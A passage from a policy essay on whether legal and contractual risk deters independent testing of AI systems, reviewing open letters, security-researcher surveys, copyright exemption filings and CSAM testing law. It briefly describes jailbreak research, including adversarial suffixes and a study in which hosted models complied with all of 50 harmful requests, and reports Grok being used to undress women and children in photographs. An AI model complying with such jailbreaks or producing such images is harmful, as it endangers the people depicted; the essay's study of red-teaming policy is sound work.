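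Still, all 37 thought that companies were developing AI too fast. Their signatures therefore reliably reflected a general worry, but not whether they accepted the letter's particular claims. The 37 may not be typical, since signers with reservations had more reason to explain themselves. But because at least a few of the best-known signers had reservations, an outsider cannot treat a signature as agreement with every sentence.

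The safe harbor letter was probably easier to agree with because it proposed modest changes that companies could make, so its signers may have meant more of what they signed. But they could have had different reasons for signing. A professor might sign to protect her students, or because she thinks companies should not police their own critics, without ever having worried about a lawsuit herself. One reader commented "Signed it" under Longpre and colleagues' launch post, but the comment doesn't indicate whether that person has ever tested a chatbot.

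Signers' testing experience is especially relevant because the safe harbor letter concerned hosted systems. Someone who works only with downloaded models, or an advocate who has never tested a chatbot, could reasonably support it. Either could have abandoned a study of a hosted system out of fear only if they had planned one.

### The people who did not sign

Nobody knows what share of AI testers the 350 signers represent. The letter might have reached most of the people who regularly test hosted systems from outside if there are only a few hundred of them, but only a small share if there are many thousands. The Pew Research Center had a similar problem when it surveyed AI experts, and warned that its results represented only those who answered, because there is "no definitive source of the makeup of AI experts". Pew's survey at least let people disagree. An open letter records only the people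 who sign it, so there is no record of those who read it and thought the danger exaggerated.

Even careful checks of an open letter's signatures can establish only that a real person signed once, not what testing that person has done or given up, or how many people declined to sign. The Future of Life Institute, for example, verifies signers' email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has someone review the names. It also contacts some signers directly or finds public statements that they have signed.

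Fear may also have kept some researchers from signing. A researcher who depends on a company's goodwill for her account or free credits may not want to criticize it in public, and a doctoral student's supervisor may tell her to stay out of it. The people with the most to lose might then be the least likely to sign. This is plausible, but without information about the people who didn't sign, we can't conclude that researchers are more afraid than the letter suggests. Someone who thinks the fear is exaggerated could likewise guess that people didn't sign because they had never had any trouble.

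### What the signatures are worth

Some of the people behind the letter and the paper released with it, such as Longpre and Southen, knew the problem at first hand. Given their experience, and that hundreds of others in and around the field endorsed their description of the danger, it is unlikely that they invented the fear or that only they felt it.

The best reason to give the letter some weight is that evidence of abandoned research is hard to get in other ways. A company can count the accounts it closes but not the people who decided against opening one. Accepting only lawsuits and published studies as evidence would undercount the most effective deterrents, because these stop research before it leads to either.

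The letter supports the claim that concern about bans and legal trouble was common among people interested in AI testing in early 2024. It provides little evidence of how strong that concern was, and almost none of how many studies researchers dropped. Readers also can't use it to separate fear of a lawsuit from fear of losing an account, because both appear in the same complaint.

### Letters that described particular projects

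Humanities scholars had more success with letters to the Copyright Office. They wanted an exemption from Section 1201 for text and data mining, the use of software to find patterns across large collections of books or films. Much of that material is on encrypted discs or in protected e-books, so the scholars had to bypass the protection to study it.

In letters of support published by Authors Alliance (2020), the Association for Computers and the Humanities said it had over 350 members, about as many people as signed the safe harbor letter. Before writing, it surveyed its members about their access to works still under copyright. Asking members about their experiences can reveal things that collecting signatures cannot, though members with complaints may be more likely to reply. In 2021, the Register found that the scholars had shown they were likely to suffer harm, and the scholars received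 their exemption.

Scholars who use text and data mining returned in the 2024 round of US copyright exemptions, the round in which the AI researchers' request failed. They wanted to let colleagues at other universities use the collections they had built. The publishers' trade association objected that they had "offered no credible evidence" of harm to those colleagues. Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, disagreed and cited the scholars' letters.

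Hoyt Long of the University of Chicago wrote that his lab constantly received requests from people hoping to use its collections of American novels. Some wanted to study how fiction represents climate, and others how African American authors write dialect. Under the existing exemption, the lab could share the collections only with collaborators, and it lacked the expertise to join these projects. Mark Algee-Hewitt said students and young academics might have to stop their own research when they moved to another university. Henry Alexander Wermer-Colan of Temple University thought outside scholars should be able to study his collection of banned books.

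Long did not name the people who had asked him for access, at least in the passage Perlmutter quoted, and Wermer-Colan was describing work that others might do. Perlmutter still accepted the letters as examples of projects that the limits had "hampered", because they showed what the research was and how the rule hindered it.

The detail in the letters also helped the other side. Allison Cooper of Bowdoin College reported that only $6,500 of a $100,000 grant had gone toward buying DVDs and breaking their encryption. Perlmutter used figures like this to conclude that the main obstacle for outside scholars was the cost of preparing a collection, not the ban on circumvention. But she found that the wording of the existing exemption also restricted them. She recommended letting outside scholars log in to another university's collection, but not letting universities send out copies.

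One reason to trust detailed letters more than general statements of concern is that they give an opponent much more to check. The scholars probably would not have included Cooper's figures if they had wanted only to make the ban look bad.

The scholars had an easier legal case because breaking the encryption on a DVD is plainly circumvention, and they were asking Perlmutter to widen an existing exemption. With better letters, the AI researchers would probably still not have won their exemption, but they could have answered her complaint that nobody had named a study stopped by fear of Section 1201.

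### What a stronger letter would include

The organizers could have learned much more by surveying the people who had already signed. Struckman and Kupiec carried out their survey in about three weeks, and the organizers had five months between the release of the safe harbor letter and their meeting at the Copyright Office. In a short questionnaire, they could have asked each signer whether she had tested a hosted system, whether she had ever dropped or changed a study because she feared a penalty, and if so, which penalty. Even a low response rate would have produced some cases to follow up.

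The most useful addition would be sworn statements about particular abandoned projects. Each researcher would explain what she had planned to test, on which company's system, and when and why she stopped. She could attach any surviving email from a university lawyer or early draft of the study plan, since people tend to remember their motives more favorably as time passes. She would also need to say whether she had other reasons to stop, such as running out of money, losing a student or finding a better question. An oath would make exaggeration riskier, although the scholars' experience suggests that Perlmutter cared more about detail than about oaths.

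She should also say what would have changed her mind. If a promise not to sue would have been enough, legal risk was probably decisive. If she would still have stopped because the company could close her account, her case supports Perlmutter's view that the obstacle was the company's control.

A researcher who abandoned a study before starting it has not broken the company's terms, so she has less to fear from describing her plan than Southen had from publishing his results. If she still worried about losing access to the company's other services, a university or professional association could keep her name confidential and let an independent reviewer check her supporting documents.

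To find out how common such cases are, the organizers would have to start with a defined group, such as everyone who had published a test of a hosted model in the previous two years, and report how many signed, refused or did not reply. That group would still leave out people too frightened to publish. Someone would also need to check whether another team had since done the same work as each abandoned study. If so, the public may have lost very little.

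## What surveys of researchers have found

In the winter of 2025–26, two journalists asked security researchers whether anyone had threatened them over their work and how they had responded. The respondents look for software flaws, investigate data leaks or track criminal hackers. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) reports that about half of them had received a legal threat. Nobody appears to have published a comparable survey of independent AI testers, so most of the available figures on fear of legal action come from computer security.

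### Threats against security researchers

Dissent Doe, a pseudonymous journalist at DataBreaches.net, and Zack Whittaker, who writes a security newsletter, ran an online survey from December 20, 2025, to January 18, 2026. They promoted it on their own sites and on social media, and asked readers to share it. Of the 112 respondents, 90 described themselves as security researchers and 22 as journalists. Most of the researchers had at least seven years' experience.

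Doe and Whittaker give two main figures on legal threats that seem to conflict. They write that 69% of respondents said someone had threatened them or their employer with legal action, but also that half of respondents had received a legal threat. The explanation seems to be that the 69% is a share of only the 86 people who had reported a threat of any kind in an earlier question. That would be about 59 people, or 53% of everyone who answered. The figures by occupation support this, since 47 of the researchers (52%) and 12 of the journalists (55%) also add up to 59 people.

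Of the people who reported legal threats, 79% reported an informal one, such as an email or a phone call, and 69% reported a formal demand or letter. Only 8%, about five people, reported a lawsuit. The question also covered employers, so a researcher could answer yes if her company had received a letter that was not addressed to her.

Of the people who received a legal threat, 63% did not retract or change their work. Doe and Whittaker find this encouraging, and it does suggest that many people in the field are hard to intimidate. But the rest, about 22 people, did retract or change something. In some cases the employer made the decision because it did not want to fight a lawsuit. Other people gave in because they had no lawyer or employer to support them. Some may have corrected real mistakes, in which case no useful work was lost. Doe and Whittaker asked whether the threats were justified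 but did not count the answers.

A question about retractions also misses anyone who never started a study. The survey's closest measure of a chilling effect is a later question, "Has the fear of threats ever affected your research or reporting?" Forty-nine people, or 44%, said yes. This question followed others about both criminals and lawyers, so some of the 49 may have been thinking of criminal threats rather than legal ones. Criminals had threatened 39 of the respondents, 25 of them with violence. One researcher's employer refused for a time to mention a particular gang in public because it feared for its staff and their families.

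"Affected" could also describe both a researcher who abandoned a project and one who published it under her employer's name instead of her own. The 44% therefore does not measure the share of security researchers whom legal risk deters. It does suggest that counting threats would miss some of the effect of legal risk, because some people said they had changed their work out of fear although nobody had threatened them.

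### How selection bias could halve the figure

Doe and Whittaker's announcement said that the survey was about threats. Researchers who had been threatened therefore had an obvious reason to respond, while those who had never had any trouble might have assumed the survey was not for them. Doe and Whittaker expected this selection bias and warned that their sample was not random.

The survey could greatly overstate the share of researchers who have received legal threats if those researchers were more likely to answer. Of the 90 respondents, 47 (52%) had received a threat and 43 had not. If threatened researchers were three times as likely to answer, each of the 43 would represent three times as many people in the wider population as each of the 47. The 43 would then count as 129, and the true share of threatened researchers would be 47 out of 176, or about 27%. If threatened researchers were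 twice as likely to answer, the true share would be about 35%.

The survey could also have underrepresented researchers who had been threatened. One respondent described legal disputes as isolating because they are "so hush-hush", and a lawyer might tell a client not to discuss an ongoing dispute, even anonymously. If threatened researchers were half as likely to answer as everyone else, more than two-thirds of the field would have received a threat. Given the announcement, bias toward people with a story to tell seems more likely, but its size cannot be estimated from the answers alone.

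A larger sample would not have removed the selection bias, because more responses to the same announcement would only have given a more precise figure for the kind of people who respond to it. Selection bias does not account for the 47 researchers who reported a legal threat, so the survey is better evidence that such threats happen than of how common they are.

### A survey that did not mention the law in its invitation

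Four computer scientists at the University of California, San Diego, asked security researchers about legal threats almost a decade before Doe and Whittaker's survey, which Doe and Whittaker believed was the first to measure how often researchers receive them. The earlier paper, *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, 2017), responded to a software trade group's objection in an earlier Section 1201 rulemaking that supporters of an exemption for security research had offered "very little in the record" to show that anyone was holding back. Opponents of the AI exemption made much the same complaint in 2024.

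Gamero-Garrido and colleagues collected the names of participants in public mailing lists about software flaws, removed well-known journalists, and sent 1,369 invitations. The invitation described a study of "the challenges faced by security vulnerability researchers" and did not mention the law. The survey's opening question screened out anyone who did not study such flaws. That left 139 people, and 110 of them answered enough to be useful.

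The respondents then saw, in random order, five possible reasons for deciding not to study a product. One was concern about legal challenges. The other four were that the product was not popular, the work would take too long, the researcher lacked data, or the researcher lacked computing power. These four helped hide the survey's purpose and gave Gamero-Garrido and colleagues a comparison for the legal answer.

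More than 38% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a product. Strong agreement was one and a half times as common for legal concerns as for the other reasons on average, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. For 14% of respondents, legal concerns were the only reason they strongly agreed with. But strong disagreement was also slightly more common for legal concerns. Legal risk seems to matter a great deal to some researchers and hardly at all to others, so an average level of concern would describe neither group well.

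Asked more directly, about 49% of the survey's respondents said they had feared legal action over their research, 22% had been threatened with it, and two people had been defendants in court. Slightly more than half of those who had feared legal action, about 29 people, said the fear had stopped or changed a project. They made up a quarter of the sample, well below the 38% who said they had avoided a product because of legal concerns.

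Part of the gap comes from people who gave seemingly contradictory answers. A quarter of the respondents who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that concern about it had kept them away from a product. Some may have answered carelessly, but a researcher who avoids every company with a reputation for suing has little reason to be afraid. Only people who reported fear were asked whether it had changed a project, so that question excluded anyone who had avoided the risk early enough not to fear it.

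The comments show that "changed a project" often meant giving it up. More than 15 people said they had discontinued research on a product, and one person wrote, "I sat on a vuln for a decade". This is stronger evidence of a chilling effect than anything in *Under Pressure*, because the question was specifically about what legal action had led people to do.

Selection bias could explain the large gap between the 22% who had received threats in this survey and the 52% in Doe and Whittaker's, but there may be other causes. Doe and Whittaker counted threats against employers and explicitly included informal threats. Their respondents may also have had longer careers in which to receive a threat, and companies may have become more aggressive. The neutral invitation did not eliminate bias, since only 8% of the people invited were in the results.

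### Asking 75 companies for permission

Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also tested whether researchers can avoid legal risk by asking first. Four established security researchers, two academic and two independent, wrote to 75 companies for permission to test a product. The team excluded companies it could not confirm had received the request and conversations that broke down, leaving 53 companies.

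Academics got permission from 13 of the 33 companies they approached, and independent researchers from only 2 of 20. Five companies refused outright, and the rest either did not answer or let the conversation lapse. Four wanted editorial control over the results. Although the researchers had good reputations and asked politely, they seldom got a clear answer, and even less often unconditional permission.

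No one seems to have tried this with AI developers on any scale, and the lack of reply to the email that Longpre and colleagues sent OpenAI may have been bad luck. Sending the same request to twenty developers, sometimes from a professor and sometimes from a freelance artist, would show how often developers reply and whether that depends on who is asking.

The team had trouble finding people to send the requests. Three researchers agreed and then withdrew, two of them because they feared retaliation from companies they dealt with regularly, some of which funded their projects. Surveys may therefore undercount this fear, because it can keep people from taking part.

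### The 60% figure from 2016

In 2015, the NTIA, the federal agency that later supported the AI exemption, brought together companies, civil liberties groups and security researchers to discuss how people report software flaws. One of their working groups ran the largest security survey in two parts, one for researchers and one for companies. Rapid7, a security company that took part, encouraged people to respond in an April 2016 post, *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys*. The group released the results on December 15, 2016, according to NTIA's *Multistakeholder Process*.

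The NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group's *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports on a survey of 414 researchers, about half of them in the United States and the rest in 50 other countries. The group publicized the survey through the press, social media, industry associations and personal contacts, and the report acknowledges that people with experience of reporting flaws were probably overrepresented.

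Sixty percent of the researchers selected the threat of legal action when asked about their "reasons for hesitation" in deciding whether to report a flaw they had already found. They could select as many of seven reasons as they liked, and the threat of legal action was at the top of the list. The report's summary describes this as a reason they "might not work with a vendor to disclose", which goes further than the question did, because a researcher could select it just because she had thought of the risk, and still report the flaw.

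In the same survey, 60% of researchers had fears about legal risk, but 92% usually reported flaws to the company or to a third party that would coordinate with it, and only 4% usually told nobody. The working group concluded that legal fear was not "a barrier per se", although it might sometimes change how a researcher chose to report.

The checkboxes also made the answers about communication with companies hard to interpret, as the working group acknowledged. About 55% of respondents said this communication was mostly frustrating and 61% said it was mostly productive, so a fair number must have chosen both. A survey of AI testers could have the same problem if it asked about "companies" in general, since a tester may have had a good experience with one developer and a bad one with another.

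The 2016 survey is weak evidence that legal risk stops people from doing research. Its question about reporting would still be useful in a survey of AI testers, who may find a serious fault and not report it because they broke the terms of service to find it.

### Interviews with researchers who had faced legal risk

Interviews can explain why two researchers respond differently to the same rule. Joseph Lorenzo Hall and Stan Adams of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that was campaigning for changes to the law, interviewed 20 security researchers for a 2018 report. *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research* (Schneier, 2018) quotes the organization's announcement that half were academics. According to Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities*, the first few interviewees suggested others. This is a practical way to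 find people who value their privacy, but interviewees may recommend colleagues who share their views.

Nearly half of the interviewees considered the Digital Millennium Copyright Act a significant legal risk, according to Gizmodo's *New Study Makes Clear Just How Risky It Is*. That is roughly nine of about 20 people, so the proportion means little. The interviewees disagreed about terms of service. Some avoided any product that required accepting such terms, because they thought a breach might expose them to prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Others thought the terms were unenforceable and carried on.

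Most of those who named the copyright law believed they could tell when it might apply to their work, but few were confident about what it then allowed them to do. Hall and Adams also found that some researchers misunderstood the barriers they faced. Tim Boucher may have been mistaken in this way when he feared that a second Midjourney account would violate Section 1201.

The most detailed interview study is *Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (2026), for which Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers with experience of legal risk in the United States or Britain, and eight professionals who support such researchers. The researchers described 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. The interviews took 54 hours, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a summary by disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for security researchers.

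Some interviewees had abandoned projects or avoided whole areas of research. Some had found flaws and kept them secret, a practice that Park and Thomas call stockpiling. Others had continued despite the risk. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026), an article about the study, reports that a legal threat could be expensive and disruptive even when its basis was doubtful and nobody followed it through. One person who received threats in graduate school was too frightened to eat.

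Park invited people who had "experienced legal risks", including those who had only had to think seriously about them. That makes sense for a study of how researchers cope with legal risk, but it means the interviews can't be used to estimate how many researchers face it. Park and Thomas are careful to describe their findings as qualitative. *Above the Parapets* is less careful when it says that stockpiling is happening "at scale". Three interviewees had received offers of life-changing money for the flaws they were keeping secret, which is alarming but doesn't show how widespread stockpiling is.

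The interviewees named contract law as a source of risk far more often than anything else, including the CFAA and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They said essential research often involved possible breaches of terms of service. This is the study's most relevant finding for AI testing, because anyone who tests a hosted model has accepted such terms. It fits Shira Perlmutter's finding that contracts restrict research, but the interviewees saw a contract as a legal danger in itself, not only as the company's reason for closing an account.

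Park and Thomas's interviewees had more bad experiences than good with their universities' lawyers, though some got strong support. One warned that those lawyers "are there to protect the university". Researchers who had worked in both academia and industry generally felt better protected in industry. These accounts suggest less support than Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had in mind when they suspected that academics were less afraid of legal threats because their universities' lawyers would defend them. A university affiliation may therefore help a tester get permission from a company without helping her much if the company later threatens her.

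### Algorithm auditors

The published survey that comes closest to covering AI testers predates ChatGPT. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) studied auditors who look for bias and other harm in automated systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or recognizes faces. They identified 438 people at 189 organizations, sent a survey to contacts at all 189, and received 152 responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit. The others included researchers and advocates interested in the subject.

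The auditors ranked companies' unwillingness to be audited and the cost of audits above all other barriers. This ranking is weak evidence that legal fear is a minor problem for independent testers, because only 11 respondents described themselves as third-party auditors, who have no contract with the company they examine. More were employees of the company or contractors working for it, who cannot begin unless the company agrees, whereas a journalist who tests a public website does not need its consent. With only 11 third-party auditors, one person's answer would also have changed that group's results by nine percentage points.

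The survey also reported ten things that auditors needed but lacked, such as access to a system's data or the power to require changes to the system. Protection from legal action was not among them. The low profile of legal risk in the results may reflect the survey's questions as much as auditors' concerns.

Costanza-Chock and colleagues also interviewed leaders in the field, only one of whom was a third-party auditor. This auditor, a journalist who collected data from websites automatically, called the law probably the "biggest barrier". The journalist knew about *Sandvig*, the 2020 decision that breaking a website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA, but said the Act still "constantly hangs as a specter over the work we do". One journalist cannot represent all independent auditors, but the contrast with the survey's ranking is a good reason to analyze outsiders separately.

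Several interviewees described legal fear inside the companies. Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an auditing firm, said some legal teams believed they were better protected if they did not know how much their models discriminated. The law can therefore discourage testing even when it threatens no tester, because a company that fears what an audit might reveal has a reason not to allow one. A promise not to sue outsiders would not remove that reason.

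### The missing survey of AI testers

None of these studies asked a defined group of independent AI testers whether fear of a lawsuit or a ban had changed their research. They approached different people and asked them different things:

| Study | Who answered | How the researchers found them | Closest question to a chilling effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA Awareness and Adoption Group, 2016 | 414 security researchers | Press, social media and personal contacts | What makes you hesitate to report a flaw? |
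| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2017 | 110 security researchers | Emails to people on specialist mailing lists | Has fear of legal action stopped or changed a project? |
| Center for Democracy and Technology, 2018 | 20 security researchers | Referrals from earlier interviewees | How do you decide which projects to pursue or avoid? |
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 2022 | 152 people, including 56 auditors | Contacts at 189 organizations | What are the main barriers to auditing? |
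| Doe and Whittaker, 2026 | 90 security researchers and 22 journalists | Public announcement of a survey on threats | Has fear of threats affected your work? |
| Park and Thomas, 2026 | 36 researchers and eight supporting professionals | Call for people with experience of legal risk | How has legal risk affected your research? |

There is no survey behind the claim that legal risk deters AI testing, yet policymakers have repeated it. In June 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* referred to "suppressive effects" on AI research caused by companies' terms of service, and cited earlier papers and the March 2024 open letter in support.

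Nobody has asked AI testers whether they fear legal action, so the lack of data doesn't show that such fear is rare. The surveys of security researchers make it plausible that a substantial minority of AI testers have avoided some work. But applying the 38% figure from the 2017 survey to AI would be a guess, because its respondents studied a different technology, mostly in products they could buy and take apart, and most of them did not risk losing access to what they studied.

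Part of the difficulty is finding enough AI testers. In the fall of 2025, Ithaka S+R (2026), a research organization that studies higher education, received 4,003 responses to a national survey of academic researchers that included questions on academic freedom. If one in fifty respondents had tested a hosted AI system, the survey would have reached about 80 testers, but none of the artists and journalists who also test these systems. A general survey could include a few questions about AI testing, but the main survey would have to target people who do it.

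### What a good survey of AI testers would ask

The organizers would first need a list of people to invite. Researchers who have published tests of hosted models are easy to find, but fear did not stop them, so the list should also include other people with the skills to test these systems. These could be researchers who have written papers on algorithmic bias, technology reporters who belong to journalists' associations, and artists who work with image generators. An opening question could then identify anyone who had tested a hosted model or seriously considered it.

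The invitation should describe a study of obstacles to AI evaluation and leave out lawsuits, as Gamero-Garrido and colleagues did. With 300 answers from a random sample, a result of 25% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. To check for selection bias, the organizers could telephone a hundred people who had not replied and ask each a single question about abandoned projects. If these people reported far fewer abandoned projects than the original respondents, the organizers would have some basis for correcting the result, instead of guessing whether worried testers were two or three times as likely to answer.

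The four parts of a chilling effect call for different questions. Lawyers have to determine whether a rule exists, but a survey can find out what testers believe about it. It could ask each tester which system they use most and whether they think its terms allow jailbreaking, automated questions or a second account after a ban. The organizers could compare the answers with the actual terms. If testers often believe that lawful and permitted work is forbidden, better guidance would help. If they understand the terms correctly and stay away for that reason, the company would have to change the terms.

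Asking researchers whether they are "concerned" about legal action encourages almost all of them to say yes. It would be better to ask how likely they think it is, from 0 to 100%, that a particular study would lead to an account ban, a threatening letter, a lawsuit or a criminal charge, with separate estimates of the likelihood of each and the damage it would do. Longpre and colleagues point out that researchers may depend on the same account for other work, so a ban that would delay one person by an afternoon might end another's doctorate.

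Everyone should get the questions about what testers did, including people who say they are not afraid, since they may feel safe because they avoid risky systems. The survey could ask how many tests of hosted systems each person planned in the past two years, and how many of those they completed, dropped, narrowed or moved to a downloadable model. For the most recent change, respondents would choose from a randomly ordered list of reasons that included money, time, rate limits, a lawyer's advice, fear of a ban and fear of a lawsuit. They would then name the single obstacle whose removal would have let the original study go ahead.

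People may not know the true answer to that last question, so the organizers could add a small experiment. Everyone would read about the same imaginary study of a chatbot and say whether they would run it. A randomly chosen third would read that the company had promised not to sue, another third that it had promised not to close the researcher's account, and the rest that it had promised nothing. Because the groups were assigned at random, a clear difference between them would be due to the promise. Respondents might claim to be braver than they really are, but this should affect all three groups, and comparing them would show which of the two safe harbors matters more.

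The survey alone would not show whether useful work was lost. Respondents could describe each abandoned study in two or three sentences and say whether they knew of anyone who had since done it. They could also report whether they had found a fault and told nobody. Other experts would then search for published work that answered the same question and rate the value of any study that had no published equivalent. Since researchers tend to think well of their own ideas, the experts should receive the abandoned plans mixed with plans for studies that went ahead, without knowing which were which.

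## What researchers did: studies dropped, narrowed or moved to other systems

Researchers who fear a penalty can drop a study, narrow it, or move it to a system whose owner cannot punish them. Moves to other systems should be the easiest to observe, because published papers list the models tested.

### The move to downloadable models

Longpre and colleagues reported in early 2024 that outside testing clustered on Llama and OpenAI models, based on their own "experience and discussions" rather than a count of papers. Unlike researchers testing Llama, those testing OpenAI's models had accounts to lose. Many researchers were "tentative" about red-teaming these models, but enough went ahead to make OpenAI one of the two most tested companies.

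Researchers also have technical reasons to download a model. They may want to compare it before and after its safety training, or to examine the numbers inside it, and companies rarely allow either on a hosted system. Some attacks need that access. Zou and colleagues (2023) found random-looking adversarial suffixes by calculating how each change to a suffix affected models they had downloaded. They then tried the finished suffixes on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard, and some worked there too. Because the first stage required access to the models' internals, their use of downloadable models for it is not evidence that they feared legal action.

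The 2024 observation is almost three years old. A count of the models used in 2025 and 2026 papers would be more current, but it would have the same ambiguity unless it also recorded why researchers chose each model. Few papers explain such choices as openly as *Masterkey*, which gave the risk of suspension as one reason for keeping an experiment small.

Bias studies would be better evidence, because most of them don't need the model's weights. If they also cluster on downloadable models, the need for weights is a weaker explanation, but researchers might still choose those models because of cost or because they want a model that doesn't change, rather than because they fear a ban.

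### The steady supply of studies on closed systems

Researchers outside the companies keep publishing attacks on hosted models. Some studies listed by Longpre and colleagues used companies' own customization services to remove a model's safety training. In a paper presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2025, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, of the Swiss university EPFL, reported getting GPT-4o and every Claude model they tested to comply with all 50 of their harmful requests. The paper also covers attacks on a range of downloadable models, so a simple tally would have to count it under both hosted and downloadable models.

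In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, a memo proposing legislation, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) wrote that much of the published research comes from labs "with direct connections to the AI companies they are assessing". They thought thousands of less well-connected researchers might be unwilling to take the legal risk. If so, many papers could still be published even if most of the people able to do the work stayed out of it.

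They gave no figures, but much of the claim can be checked against published papers, which list their authors' employers, often their funding, and in many cases free credits from a company. If company connections were much more common among researchers who test hosted models than among those who test downloadable ones, that would support the memo's explanation, though the connected researchers may also just be the ones with the most money and experience.

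A rising number of papers doesn't show whether fear of penalties deters research, because the field is growing too. Suppose 1,000 people can test hosted models and 200 of them publish a test in a given year. Two years later, 3,000 people can test them and 400 publish. Output has doubled, but the share who publish has fallen from 20% to 13%. Fear might explain the fall, or the newcomers might prefer other subjects. The popularity of Llama and the number of papers on ChatGPT don't show how many studies would exist if nobody feared a penalty.

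### Testing for child sexual abuse material

A researcher who downloads an image generator to test whether it will produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM) still faces legal risk, because if it does, the illegal image is on her own computer.

US federal law bans making, distributing and possessing sexually explicit images of real children. The ban also covers many computer-generated images, including innocent photographs of real children that someone has altered. Another statute, Section 1466A, covers obscene images of children who don't exist. In its commentary *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, the law firm Traverse Legal warns AI companies that they may face charges under this statute even if no real child was involved.

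Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explained that the Constitution protects some of this AI-generated material as speech, but not images such as fake pornographic pictures of teenage girls. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge against Steven Anderegg of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home, but left the charges of producing and distributing them in place. These distinctions offer a tester little reassurance, because she would be producing the images and can't know in advance whether the next one will resemble a real child or whether a jury would find it obscene.

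Federal law also gives a defense to someone charged with possessing fewer than three images who promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. The defense may protect a person who comes across an image by accident, but it would be of little use in a systematic test, which needs many attempts. It also does not apply to a charge of production.

Mithani (2025) reported in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that federal law has no exception for testing. Arkansas has written one into its own law, but that exception does not bind federal prosecutors. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives reports of child sexual abuse material from technology companies, has federal authorization to handle it.

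Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, and her co-authors found that legal risk was "hindering" tests for CSAM at mainstream AI companies, according to Stanford's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. They interviewed 52 people between June 2024 and February 2025, but most of the interviews concerned other matters, such as how schools handle fake nude pictures of pupils. Pfefferkorn (2025) notes in *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that only eight of the 52 worked at online platforms, a group that included AI companies, and that the team could not get an interview with any firm that sells red-teaming. The finding therefore comes from a handful of well-placed people, and it concerns companies testing their own models, not independent researchers.

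The best evidence from outside the AI companies comes from Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse. David Rust-Smith, a senior engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if it could, but held back "because there's so much uncertainty around which parts of this are risky". He was describing his own organization, and he named both the kind of work it was not doing and the law as the reason.

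Thorn still does some testing, offering AI companies red-team sessions on child safety, and the industry has found ways to test without asking for illegal images. Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from an association of technology companies, recommends lawful substitutes where direct testing is impossible. The guide says that the legal limits reduce what testing can reveal, but that the results are still useful.

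One substitute for direct testing is to check separately whether a model can draw a child and whether it can draw a nude adult. Thorn suggests that a model able to do both can probably combine them. This identifies a dangerous model without producing anything illegal, but it is less helpful for deciding whether a fix has worked. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani that her team had removed about 94% of the training images of one concept, such as children, and the model could still draw a child wearing glasses. A company that removed most pictures of children from its training data might therefore wrongly believe it had solved the problem, and a direct test would be the obvious way to find out.

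Companies' tests sometimes produce illegal images. The Tech Coalition has written a standard form for reporting these images to NCMEC, and the form explains that there is no ordinary suspect or victim. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts test for child sexual exploitation material but did not describe their methods. Few companies discuss this testing publicly, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it the law has prevented.

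The law may not be the only obstacle. In January 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, were getting it to undress women and children in photographs. Pfefferkorn (2026) argued in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem*, a *New York Times* opinion piece, that fear of prosecution deters companies from rigorous testing. *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a response on the blog Pixel Envy, expressed doubt that xAI wanted to test at all. A company that would rather not look for a problem can use the law as an excuse. This doubt does not apply to Thorn, because looking for such problems is its purpose.

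It's also unclear how much abuse the tests researchers didn't run would have prevented. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. But offenders make many of their images with downloaded models they have altered, and better testing of commercial products would not prevent those images.

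Even so, this is the clearest case of the law stopping a test, because the law alone can explain why testers stay away, without any contract or account ban.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow exemption for testing. The Justice Department could also announce that it will not prosecute, though a later administration could reverse that. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks the states for a good-faith safe harbor and for clearer rules on when a mere attempt is a crime. Opponents worry that offenders would pose as testers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn has suggested limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would still leave independent researchers at legal risk.

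### Britain's plan for authorized testers

In November 2025 the UK Home Office stated in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether an AI system could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. The memorandum was meant to justify new powers, but the government had little reason to invent a flaw in its own criminal law.

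Ministers proposed a defense for testers authorized by the Home Secretary. The government could attach conditions to an authorization, charge for it, and suspend or withdraw it. Testers who broke the conditions could be fined. CARE, a Christian charity, expected the testers to come from the technology industry and child protection charities (*Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse*, 2025), though the Home Office's description does not rule out universities.

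The proposal became law in the Crime and Policing Act on April 29, 2026. But the Act only lets ministers create the defense through regulations, which Parliament must approve. According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing, only certain parts of the Act took effect on June 29. It is unclear whether the government has since made the regulations or authorized anyone.

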